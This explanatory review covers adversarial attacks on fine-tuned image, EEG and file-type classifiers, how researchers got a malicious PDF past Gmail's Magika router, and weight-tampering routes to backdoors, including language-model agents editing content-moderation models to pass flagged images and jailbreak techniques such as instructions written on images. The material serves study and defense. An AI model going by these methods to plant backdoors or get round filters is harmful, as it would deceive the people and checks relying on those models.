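
Ban and Dong used this to make a single perturbation for each base model that would work on any image and any downstream task, so the attacker doesn't need to know the task. The perturbation makes the first layers respond as strongly as possible instead of imitating a guide image, and the strong response drowns out the useful signal. They fine-tuned the base models on ten datasets and added the perturbation to the test images. On average, the downstream models misclassified 72.2% and 77.8% of these images for the two convolutional base models, and 95.3% for the vision transformer.

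The first-layer attack was poor at fooling the base model. With one of the convolutional networks, a simple version caused errors on 37% of ImageNet images but 67% of downstream images. An older method that targeted the output layer caused errors on 88% of ImageNet images but 44% of downstream images. An attack's success on the base model is therefore a poor predictor of its success on downstream models.

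More fine-tuning did not necessarily help either. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 95.4% after five passes through the training data to about 97% after nineteen, but accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 29%.

In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a separate perturbation for each image. Their method (DTA) alters an image until the base model's representation of it points in a very different direction from the original's. It starts with the first layer and, if that doesn't change the representation enough, looks for the four most vulnerable layers further on. They tested it on vision transformers trained with labeled images (AugReg), by filling in hidden parts of images (MAE), or by comparing views of unlabeled images (DINO).

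The table shows the average error rate over ten datasets, with a budget of 10/255. LoRA is a common kind of adapter.

| Base model | Single perturbation, full fine-tuning | Single perturbation, LoRA | DTA, full fine-tuning | DTA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 34.4% | 45.6% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| MAE | 94.7% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| DINO | 23.0% | 48.7% | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| Average | 50.7% | 63.2% | 93.1% | 95.2% |

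Ban and Dong's high success rate on a vision transformer seems to have been specific to MAE, the only kind they used in their main tests. Zheng and colleagues found that the most vulnerable layers were the first three in the MAE model, the middle ones in the DINO model and the last two in the AugReg model. The premise that downstream models keep their early layers is therefore only part of the explanation, because attacks through later layers can also still work after fine-tuning, even though those layers usually change more.

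Both teams counted every error on the altered images, including those the model would have made anyway, so the attacks' true effect is somewhat smaller. Still, random guessing among ten categories gives an error rate of 90%, so a model with a rate near that does little better than guessing on the altered images.

DTA succeeded less often in some settings. Its average success rate fell to 75% on a larger transformer. On photographs of house numbers, it reached only 37% against the fully fine-tuned DINO model, compared with 78% when the developer used LoRA. When the base model had been adversarially trained, the success rate fell below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. Changing the task gave less protection, as the same attack cut the score of a model that outlines objects in a scene from 48.1 to 15.5.

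### Attacking a copy or attacking the base model

Arakelyan and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2025, with 352 downstream models and about 20,000 pairings of surrogate and target. They compared two strategies. In a proxy attack, the attacker fine-tunes their own copy of the base model and computes adversarial examples on the finished copy. In a backbone attack, the attacker uses only the base model, and alters the image to maximize

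1 − cos(*T*(*x′*), *T*(*x*))

which pushes the new representation away from the old one, much as DTA does.

Proxy attacks were almost as effective as white-box attacks when the target's developer had trained only new final layers. They were much weaker when the developer had fine-tuned the whole model, and knowing more about how the target was trained then barely helped the attacker. By contrast, Arakelyan and colleagues report that backbone attacks were highly effective in both cases and beat almost all proxy attacks.

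These findings are compatible, even though both strategies start from the same base model and fine-tuning should disturb both. A proxy attack depends on the boundaries of the attacker's own copy. Two developers who fine-tune the same base model separately will get different boundaries, and full fine-tuning also changes the layers beneath them. A backbone attack only has to change the representation so much that later layers can no longer use it, which doesn't require targeting any boundary.

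Such an attack can also tolerate more drift than an attempt to imitate a guide image. The triangle inequality gives

‖*S*(*x′*) − *S*(*x*)‖ ≥ ‖*T*(*x′*) − *T*(*x*)‖ − ‖*S*(*x′*) − *T*(*x′*)‖ − ‖*S*(*x*) − *T*(*x*)‖

Suppose fine-tuning moves the representation of every image by up to 2 units. If a backbone attack moves an image's representation by 10 units in the base model, it must move it by at least 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 units in the downstream model. If an imitation attack brings an image within 1 unit of its guide image in the base model, the two may be as much as 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 units apart in the downstream model, and could well fall in different categories. A large displacement doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, but this difference would explain why full fine-tuning hurt Wang and colleagues' targeted attack on flowers so much more than it hurt DTA.

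The claim that backbone attacks work "regardless" of tuning is therefore plausible for untargeted attacks on images. Fine-tuning may still affect these attacks, and an attacker may not be able to choose which wrong answer the model gives.

Arakelyan and colleagues also say that backbone attacks outperform a strong black-box method, but they allowed that method only ten queries per image. They say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. An attacker who can send thousands of queries might do better with a black-box method than with an attack through the base model.

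For one base model, attacks using surrogates trained with the same dataset and settings as the target, apart from the batch size, were on average no more effective than a backbone attack. A developer who uses a known base model may therefore gain little protection by hiding the training details.

### Targeted attacks and brain signals

In May 2026, Lei, Yang and colleagues returned to targeted attacks in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*. Their base models were encoders, which output a representation instead of a category. The attacker chooses a guide image and trains a second network, the generator, to perturb any image so that its representation is close to the guide's. The aim is the same as in 2018, but the attacker can prepare the generator without knowing the downstream task or having any of its data.

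The ten encoders tested were all trained on CIFAR-10. When the attacker also trained the generator on CIFAR-10, the targeted success rate averaged 100% on a downstream model for CIFAR-10, 93% for STL-10 and 61% for a set of animal photographs. The rate for the animal photographs ranged from 21% to 98% depending on the encoder. Training the generator on animal photographs instead raised their average from 61% to 98%. These figures slightly overstate the effect because between 6% and 10% of the test images already belonged to the chosen category.

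The encoders in these tests were frozen, which is the easiest case for the attacker. In a separate test, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six of the encoders together with the downstream layers, and the attack's average success rate ranged from 84% to 100%. They attribute this to fine-tuning barely changing the encoders' weights. The result resembles the ants-and-bees one, and we can't tell from it whether the attack would still work after heavier fine-tuning.

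The attacker may not need the exact encoder. Generators trained on one encoder often worked on others trained on the same images by a different method, though success rates ranged from 4% to more than 99%.

*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, August 2026) compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders more systematically. It tested attacks on models that interpret brain signals recorded by electroencephalography (EEG) to recognize imagined movements, emotions or epileptic seizures. The attacker has the public encoder and 20 labeled recordings per category, and never queries the target model. The attacker averages the encoder's representations of each category's recordings to get a prototype, then alters a recording so that its representation is less like the prototype of its true category and more like the others.

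Cong and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category. With three general-purpose encoders, the attack lowered it by an average of 31.78 percentage points when the encoder was frozen and 14.02 points after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not help with a fourth encoder, designed specifically for imagined movements, where the drop was 44 to 48 points with the encoder frozen and 49 to 60 points after full fine-tuning.

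For comparison, they tried an attack that uses no labeled examples and only pushes the representation away from the original. With the three general-purpose encoders, it lowered balanced accuracy by 5.93 points on average, compared with 22.90 for their own method. The success of backbone attacks on images may therefore not extend to other kinds of data. Labeled examples helped even when they came from one person in a different dataset, recorded with different equipment. The average drop was then 16.70 points.

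None of these studies tested text classifiers. Prompts that get around one language model's refusals can also work on others, but that alone does not show how much fine-tuning changes how often they work.

### Moving a downstream model away from its base

If an attack depends on the downstream model resembling its base, a developer can try to make the two less alike. Wang and colleagues did this by unfreezing all the layers and retraining the model on the same data, while requiring the distance between *S*(*x*) and *T*(*x*), summed over the training images, to exceed a set threshold. This deliberately increases the drift in the inequality above. A higher threshold gives more protection but can lower accuracy.

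On faces, accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%, while the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.87%. On irises, accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%, and targeted attack success dropped to 12.6%. The fingerprint images no longer revealed the base model. Training the face model took about two hours instead of a few minutes.

Untargeted attacks still succeeded 91.45% of the time on faces and 94.83% on irises, as one would expect if drift mainly interferes with imitation. Drift might help protect a system that unlocks a phone, because an intruder has to pass for a particular person. It would help a filter for banned images much less, since any wrong answer may let an image through.

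Wang and colleagues also tried deleting random pixels before classification. This also cut the success rate of targeted attacks on face recognition to about 30%, but accuracy fell further, to 91.4%. They note that an attacker could get around this defense by including random deletions when computing the perturbation. They saw no equally clear way around the retraining defense, because the attacker lacks the developer's training data.

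Adversarial training is a more direct defense against untargeted attacks. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the AugReg model on CIFAR-10 with DTA examples, and it then correctly classified 87.75% of images under the same attack and 90.5% of unaltered images. A model trained against Ban and Dong's single perturbation correctly classified 97.69% of unaltered images but only 26.25% of images under DTA. The developer therefore has to train against the right kind of attack, and doing so lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

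Three of the researchers behind the May 2026 attack had proposed a way to avoid this cost in February. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, combined three encoders. Two are public ones that the developer adversarially fine-tunes, and the developer trains the third on unaltered local data. Each encoder has its own final layer, and the system gives more weight to whichever is most confident. If *m* is the highest probability that a branch assigns to any category, its weight is proportional to

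*m* e^(3(*m* − 0.5))

So a branch that is 90% confident counts about six times as much as one that is 50% confident. The idea is that the local encoder will be more confident on ordinary images and the other two on altered ones.

The defense was tested against an untargeted attack with a budget of 10/255. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 52% to 73% on STL-10, with almost no change on unaltered images. On house numbers, accuracy rose from 13% to 87% under attack and from 66% to 95% on unaltered images. Much of the gain on house numbers probably comes from having an encoder trained on them, which the undefended system lacked. On traffic signs, accuracy under attack was 75% when the developer adversarially fine-tuned on the right data and 55% when they used CIFAR-10 instead.

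Some of the protection comes from using several encoders. In one test on animal photographs, combining them without adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35% to 59%. But two of the three encoders start from public weights. An attacker who guesses which public weights were used can compute each perturbation against both sets at once. The same method makes attacks on separately trained models more likely to transfer.

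## Evading Gmail's file-type classifier when its weights were public

A company that deploys a public model without changing its weights gives attackers an exact copy of their target. Google did this in Gmail with Magika, a small neural network that identifies file types. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this and describes the defense they developed, which Gmail has since adopted. The team worked at Google and included several of Magika's developers.

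### Why the router is the easier target

A file's name doesn't reliably show its type, because the sender can change it. Magika instead reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and estimates how likely each file type is. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) trained Magika on 24 million files of 113 types. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99%.

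Gmail scans attachments in three stages. A fast check first looks for signatures of known malware. Magika and some older tools then identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specializes in malware found in that type of file. The specialized scanners require too much computation to run on every file, since Gmail scans hundreds of billions of files a week. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sends the scanners for Microsoft Office malware several million files a day that they would not otherwise have received.

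To fool a PDF malware scanner, an attacker has to disguise what the malicious part of the file does while keeping it working. Fooling Magika is much easier, because the attacker only has to change a few of the 1,536 bytes it reads and can choose bytes that don't affect how the file works. The misclassified file then goes to a scanner built for a different kind of malware. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about either scanner, but the file must still get past the signature check.

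Google had published Magika's weights, which take up about a megabyte. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the same weights, and sent several samples through Gmail, with results consistent with this. An attacker could therefore have white-box access to a component of a private system. They could compute adversarial examples on their own computer, without querying Gmail, and know in advance whether Magika would misclassify a particular file. Katzir and Elovici's objection that nobody can predict whether a single example will transfer does not apply when the surrogate and the target are the same model.

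### Five bytes and thirteen bytes

Nasr and colleagues measured the perturbation budget in bytes changed. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method two of them had helped design to find text that makes language models comply with forbidden requests. At each step, the adapted version uses the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tries other values for them and keeps the best change.

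The tests used 1,130 files, ten of each type. The first test did not require the altered files to still open. Changing five bytes, about 0.3% of what Magika reads, made it misclassify 90% of the files. More than half needed fewer than three changes.

In the second test, the files had to remain valid and keep their original function, so the search could change only bytes that the file format leaves free. This test covered seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and JavaScript. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes changed and 100% of the time with no limit on the number of bytes. Office documents needed the most changes.

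Neither figure measures how much malware would get through Gmail. The 1,130 files came from Magika's own test set, and Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded files from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, if an antivirus engine flagged them. The first test therefore measured how often Magika mistook the type of mostly ordinary files. A misclassified file may still reach a suitable scanner, for example if Gmail's other type-detection tools identify it correctly.

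The number of bytes an attacker changes matters less here than the size of a perturbation does for images. A limit on pixel changes keeps an altered photograph looking normal to people, but nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file. They use the byte count mainly to compare defenses.

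### The test on Gmail itself

Nasr and colleagues also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission, to a second account of their own. Gmail delivered it. The test depended on several conditions:

- The file had no extension. Gmail appeared to send anything named .pdf straight to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's answer, and it blocked .exe files at upload.
- Popular antivirus scanners did not recognize the sample, so it would not trigger the signature check.
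- The researchers had also altered the file to fool older file-type tools.

This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. Nasr and colleagues say the correct scanner would have caught the malware. That is plausible, but they deliberately chose a sample that popular scanners missed, so its delivery alone doesn't prove that misrouting let it through.

The missing extension also makes the attack less useful. The file opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension. Some people would be suspicious of a file without one.

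### Making the private model different

The obvious remedy is to stop using the public weights. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to do this. In each test, they assumed that the attacker knows the training method, has similar data and can train surrogate models.

The researchers first retrained Magika from a different random seed. Attacks computed on one surrogate model trained by the attacker then succeeded 35% of the time with ten bytes changed, compared with at least 90% against the public weights. But the success rate approached that of a direct attack when the attacker trained more surrogates and computed each example against all of them. This method favors weaknesses that the models share.

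Changing the architecture gave a similar result. An attacker with a single surrogate had to change more bytes, but an attacker who trained surrogates with a variety of architectures regained much of the lost success.

The third defense changed which bytes the model reads. The private model still read 1,536 bytes, but the defender secretly shifted their positions by up to a few hundred bytes. This greatly reduced transfer from a single surrogate, since changing a byte that the target never reads has no effect. However, the success rate rose above 90% when the attacker trained up to 4,096 surrogates that read from different positions. An attacker could train fewer surrogates by first sending test files to narrow down the positions, but only if they can see how the target classifies those files. A Gmail user would normally see only whether a file got through.

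Research on image classifiers also suggests that secret preprocessing gives only temporary protection. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) studied attackers who can only send images and see the resulting labels. Resizing or compressing each image before classifying it made existing attacks up to seven times less effective. But an attacker could often identify a common preprocessing step with a few hundred queries, and attacks that accounted for it worked as well as attacks on a system without it.

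Adversarial training helped only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training had allowed. Beyond that limit, attacks soon succeeded almost every time. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when it allowed ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when it allowed fifteen. At Gmail's scale, even a small drop in accuracy affects many files.

Another method, similarity unpairing, alters the public model instead of the private one. The developer fine-tunes the model before release to minimize

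classification error + *λ* cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the public and private models' gradients and *λ* sets how much weight the second term gets. This directly reduces the cosine that determines how much of an attack carries over. It worked against an attacker who used only the released model, with little loss of accuracy. But attackers could fine-tune further surrogates in the same way, and with enough of them they again needed far fewer changes.

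### The defense that Gmail adopted

Hiding the byte positions failed because an attacker could train surrogates that covered the possibilities well enough. Nasr and colleagues therefore looked for preprocessing with far more possible settings, and took it from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. AES uses a secret key to scramble data in 16-byte blocks, repeating the same operations over several rounds.

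The defender splits Magika's 1,536-byte input into 96 blocks, applies one round of AES to each, and trains the private model on the scrambled bytes. Gmail scrambles each attachment's input the same way before classifying it. The method can be public, but the key and the private model's weights must stay secret.

The model can still learn because the same block always produces the same scrambled block, so patterns typical of a file type remain recognizable. In standard AES, one round spreads a change in one byte to four bytes of the block, and a second round spreads it to all sixteen. Using more rounds cut Magika's accuracy significantly. One round would be far too weak to keep a message secret, but here the attacker never sees the scrambled bytes.

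Attacks transfer poorly because a byte change that makes a block look like part of a different file type under the attacker's key usually has an unrelated effect under Gmail's. Nasr and colleagues tested this with an attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys and computed each example against all of them. The attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time, and some of those successes may have been ordinary classification errors. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file.

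Two earlier papers, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) and *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), tested image classifiers protected by secret keys against attackers who trained surrogates with their own keys. The 2022 paper used ten such surrogates, so the test with 512 was considerably more demanding.

Defenses that hide a weakness without removing it warrant caution. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defenses and got around seven, after finding that many only made gradients harder to use. Nasr and colleagues claim only that having the public model no longer helps an attacker. Someone who obtained the key and the private weights could still fool the classifier. So could someone who changed enough bytes, even at random, and most formats have well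 over 50 bytes available to change.

An attacker could also query Gmail directly to find a file that evades the classifier. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks work less well on commercial cloud services than research papers suggest. Those papers commonly report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Each query to Gmail would require sending an attachment, which would be slow and might attract attention.

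### Whether real attackers use gradients

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that very few real attackers are known to have used gradients to harm a working system. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also looked at a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing pages.

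In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft security testers Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) similarly found that simple techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, or better. One model that usually refused dangerous requests in text often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. They also note that prompts written by hand circulate online much more widely than the strings found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method used against Magika.

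Recent email attacks fit this pattern. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes phishing messages that relied on convincing pretexts and links, where the danger appeared only after redirects or browser checks. Attackers who send files can disguise them without machine learning. *Phishing Campaign Hides Lua Loader as TrueType Font File* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a global campaign that disguised a malware loader as a font.

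Gradient-based attacks could be happening without appearing in this evidence. An incident database contains only what people notice and report, and a victim would have little reason to suspect that a few odd bytes had misled a classifier. The phishing study described earlier, also by Apruzzese and colleagues, covered only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it would have missed any adversarial example that made the detector confidently wrong. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

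Magika was an unusually practical target because its exact weights were public, the model was small, and the alternative, hiding malware from a specialized scanner, was laborious. Public weights would help even an attacker who doesn't use gradients, since anyone can try random changes on their own copy until one works. Nasr and colleagues showed that the attack was possible, but they do not report that any criminal had used it.

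Attackers may also need less expertise than they used to. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defenses against adversarial examples without human help. One system broke 13% of the real defenses and a stronger model broke 21%. Those results date from March 2025, so current models can probably do better.

### Keeping the public release

Fratantonio and colleagues warned in 2024 that attackers might use Magika's public weights to evade it. Gmail adopted Magika anyway because it was more accurate than older tools on many important file types. Nasr and colleagues accept that publishing the model made the attack easier, but argue that publication also let researchers study and improve a real system. They released the code for their defense but not for the attack.

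Google has continued to publish Magika while using a different version in Gmail. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reported over a million downloads a month and support for more than 200 file types. The private key protects only Gmail. Another organization that uses the public weights to decide which scanner sees a file is about as vulnerable as Gmail was, unless it has other checks that catch misclassified files.

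## Changing a model's behavior by altering its stored weights

An evasion attack can only exploit weaknesses that a model already has. An attacker who can alter the weights can add a weakness of their own choosing. There are three main ways to do this:

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The weights, training examples and some computing power | Anyone who uses the altered file |
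| Calculated edit | The weights and an idea of how the trigger appears inside the model | Anyone who uses the altered file |
| Bit flips in memory | A program on the victim's machine, a copy of the weights and a map of faults in the machine's memory | Users of that running copy |

### Training on examples with a trigger

The attack mentioned earlier, in which training images were given a small patch and a new label, comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and then tests it on their own images. None of these images contains the trigger, so the test can't reveal the backdoor.

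In one experiment, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the model mistake one digit for another. The altered models' error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the normal model's 0.5%, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

They also trained a detector of American traffic signs to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when the stop signs had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them. The detector made this mistake on 90% to 94% of stop signs with stickers, depending on the sticker's design. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it.

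Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.0% for the normal detector and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the altered ones. But with one sticker design, a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each category separately might have noticed this drop.

Gu and colleagues then found that some neurons in the traffic-sign detector responded only when the trigger was present. Training had in effect built a small trigger detector into the network. An attacker with access to the weights can try to build one directly by editing them.

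### Calculating a small edit

Much of a neural network's work consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Suppose that a layer with matrix *W* receives the vector *k* when the trigger is present, and the attacker wants it to output *v*. It currently outputs *Wk*, so the attacker needs to add the difference, *v* − *Wk*, but only when the input is *k*. This matrix does so:

*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

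Here *k*ᵀ is *k* written as a row, and *k*ᵀ*k* is the squared length of *k*. Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*.

For example, let *W* be the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let *k* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 2). Then *v* − *Wk* = (−1, 2) and *k*ᵀ*k* = 1. The matrix to add has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), so *W′* has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). *W′* sends (1, 0) to (0, 2), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1). If every test input reaches this layer as a multiple of (0, 1), an accuracy test gives the same result before and after the edit.

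Real inputs are rarely so tidy. For any input *x*, the edit changes the layer's output by

(*v* − *Wk*) (*k* · *x*) / (*k* · *k*)

so the side effects depend on how much *x* overlaps with *k*. In the example, the input (0.1, 1) now gives (0, 1.2) instead of (0.1, 1), which may be harmless. The input (1, 1) gives (0, 3) instead of (1, 1), which may not be. The attacker therefore wants a trigger whose vector has little in common with those of ordinary inputs. Large layers make this easier, because they have many directions that ordinary inputs hardly use.

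The number of changed weights does not reliably indicate the size of the effect. The example changes two of four weights, but the same formula would change every weight in the matrix if *k* and *v* − *Wk* had no zero entries, though perhaps each by very little.

The formula covers only one layer, so the attacker must also find a *v* that the later layers will turn into the desired answer. This usually means running the model or studying its weights closely. Researchers first developed these edits for legitimate purposes, such as correcting a fact in a language model. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites ROME as an example, and BadEdit as a method that adapts the idea to backdoors with a small set of poisoned examples.

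### A tampered part in an unfamiliar system

Ji and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker who publishes a tampered base model can succeed even without knowing anything about the systems that others will build on it. They tampered with feature extractors, the part of a model that turns an input into a representation, and built complete systems on them. They assumed that the attacker doesn't know the rest of the system, its training data or how its developer will fine-tune it, and cannot alter the inputs.

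The trigger in this attack is one particular input, such as a photograph of a certain person, instead of a pattern that works on any image. The attacker also needs one example from the category they want the system to output. They make small changes to weights that strongly affect the trigger's representation but have little effect on the other example's, until the two representations are similar. The rest of the system will then probably give both inputs the same label, as in the attack on frozen layers, but here the attacker changes the weights instead of the image.

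These are the results for three of the systems after full fine-tuning:

| System | Accuracy with the genuine extractor | Accuracy lost with the tampered one | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of skin lesions | 77.2% | 0.3 points | 98% |
| Recognition of spoken digits | 82.2% | 0.6 points | 96% |
| Face recognition | 90.2% | 0.3 points | 97% |

Accuracy differences this small can arise by chance when a developer trains the same model twice. The fourth system predicted steering angles from three cameras, and only one of its three extractors was tampered with. Its squared error on triggers was 0.22, about twelve times the genuine system's average.

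The attack also worked when the rest of the system was designed differently, succeeding 99%, 94% and 80% of the time with three other skin-lesion classifiers. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because such classifiers are usually simple, so moving an input's representation toward a category reliably moves the answer toward it too.

An attacker has to balance success against side effects. When Ji and colleagues restricted the edit to very few weights, the success rate on skin lesions fell to 76%. When they allowed many more, the success rate was 80%, but accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Planting ten triggers at once also lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and all ten worked in 90% of trials.

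The attack is narrower than a backdoor with a reusable trigger. It worked on noisy versions of the chosen input, but Ji and colleagues did not test it on a new photograph of the same person, for example. An attacker trying to impersonate a colleague at a door would need the camera to take a picture very close to the one they planned for.

### Language models that write the edit

In November 2026, several teams tested whether general-purpose language models could make such edits from written instructions. Researchers call this weight-space programming. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) explains that a language model replaces the editing algorithm used in earlier methods and chooses which weights to inspect and what to write.

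In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the weights of three small models and asked them to add a backdoor to each. The language models had no examples from the task, could not run the target model or compute its gradients, and got no feedback on the result. The table shows how many of the five succeeded on each small model, and the effect of the edits by GPT-6 Astra, the only one to succeed on all three.

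| Target model | Editors that succeeded | Weights Astra changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 5 of 5 | 6 | 94.99% | 94.99% |
| ResNet-18 for photographs | 4 of 5 | 83,407 | 91.96% | 90.53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B for news topics | 1 of 5 | 119,300 | 94.79% | 94.50% |

Every successful edit made the model put all the test inputs with the trigger into the attacker's category. The four unsuccessful edits to the news model worked on at most 3.45% of those inputs. Astra's edit to the digit network changed six of its about 235,000 weights.

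Changing fewer weights did not always do less damage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the smallest successful edit to the photograph model, changing 29,769 weights, but the model's accuracy fell to 69.47%. The edited model also put 24% of ordinary images from other categories into the attacker's category, and any normal accuracy test would have detected this damage.

A 100% attack success rate here describes a single edited model. Wang, Lu and Li did not have complete records of repeated attempts, so the rate does not show that a request to Astra always produces a working backdoor.

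Dabholkar and colleagues tried larger targets under easier conditions, using five vision-language models with up to 4.3 billion weights. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, could run the target on sample images and received scores on a hidden test set, but could not train the model or compute gradients. The agents designed both the weight edit and the trigger, which could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, too little for people to notice.

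Three of the targets were content-moderation models. When the trigger was present, they rated as safe 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. The other two answered questions about text in images, and gave the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time. The lowest figure came from a set of scanned receipts, where the attack often failed on tall, narrow images. Scores on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points.

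The agents edited no more than about 0.02% of the weights, and each completed run cost less than $30. They often reused neurons that ordinary images barely activated. This limits side effects for the same reason that choosing a *k* that doesn't overlap with ordinary inputs does. A safety filter blocked one run, in which the Mythos agent was supposed to edit a moderation model.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, test language models on 42 tasks that involve working with weights, such as working out what a network does, repairing it or writing one from scratch. They conclude that the best agents can read small networks and write simple control programs as weights, but "cannot yet patch language models". Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 overall.

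Opus 5.5 was also one of the agents that planted working backdoors for Dabholkar and colleagues, so the tasks probably explain the difference. Planting a backdoor adds one narrow behavior to a model that already works, while repairing a model requires finding out what is wrong. Being able to run the target thousands of times must also have helped.

### Flipping bits in memory

Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and some bits affect the weight's value far more than others. In a common 8-bit format, the first bit counts for −128 and the last for 1. The number 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping its last bit gives 4, while flipping its first gives −123. In the 32-bit floating-point format, flipping a single bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

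Attackers can sometimes flip bits in memory that they don't have permission to write to. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electrical charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighboring rows before the chip can refresh it. The program needs no special privileges, but it must run on the same physical machine as the model, such as a shared cloud server.

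*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why flipping bits in a model's stored weights is harder than earlier research made it look. One attack on a small image classifier required flipping 84 particular bits, another 12 and a third only one. But only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ even between chips of the same model, so an attacker may not be able to flip the bits the attack requires.

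An attacker who hammers a page of memory to flip one bit may also flip several others, which can spoil the backdoor or ruin the model's accuracy. A standard page holds 32,768 bits, so if 0.05% of them are vulnerable, the page has about 16 bits that could flip.

In Roy and colleagues' attack, the attacker therefore first maps which bits flip on the victim's memory chip, then looks for a way to place the weights in memory so that all the flips together produce a backdoor. On three commercial chips and two image classifiers, the attack success rate was close to 90%, with accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images above 83%. The unaltered ResNet-18 in the language-model experiment classified 91.96% of the same kind of images correctly. Although the networks differ, the comparison suggests that bit flips may reduce accuracy more than a well-made edit to the file.

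*BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a similar attack that also begins by mapping the faults of a particular chip. This preparation makes sense against a service that runs the same model on the same machine for a long time. The attack would be a poor way to reach many users, because the altered weights exist only in that machine's memory. Checking the stored file would reveal nothing wrong, and reloading it would normally remove the backdoor.

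### What a tamperer can aim for

In most of these experiments, researchers tried to make the model commit a chosen error, such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. A tamperer can also try to make a model slow or expensive to run, make it leak the data that others use to fine-tune it, or make an agent take unwanted actions. The evidence here for all four effects comes from laboratory demonstrations, which show that these attacks are possible but not how often, if ever, attackers have used them against real users.

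*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that slow a model down. A language model produces text piece by piece until it outputs an end marker. If a tamperer makes that marker less likely, answers become longer and take more computation. An object detector first proposes many candidate boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes could mean a hundred times as many comparisons. Researchers have used bit flips to attack both text generation and duplicate removal.

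A slower model may still give the right answers, so someone who monitors only accuracy could miss the attack. The harm depends on the system around the model. Limiting answer length also limits the computation each answer takes, but in a self-driving car, a one-second delay could be dangerous.

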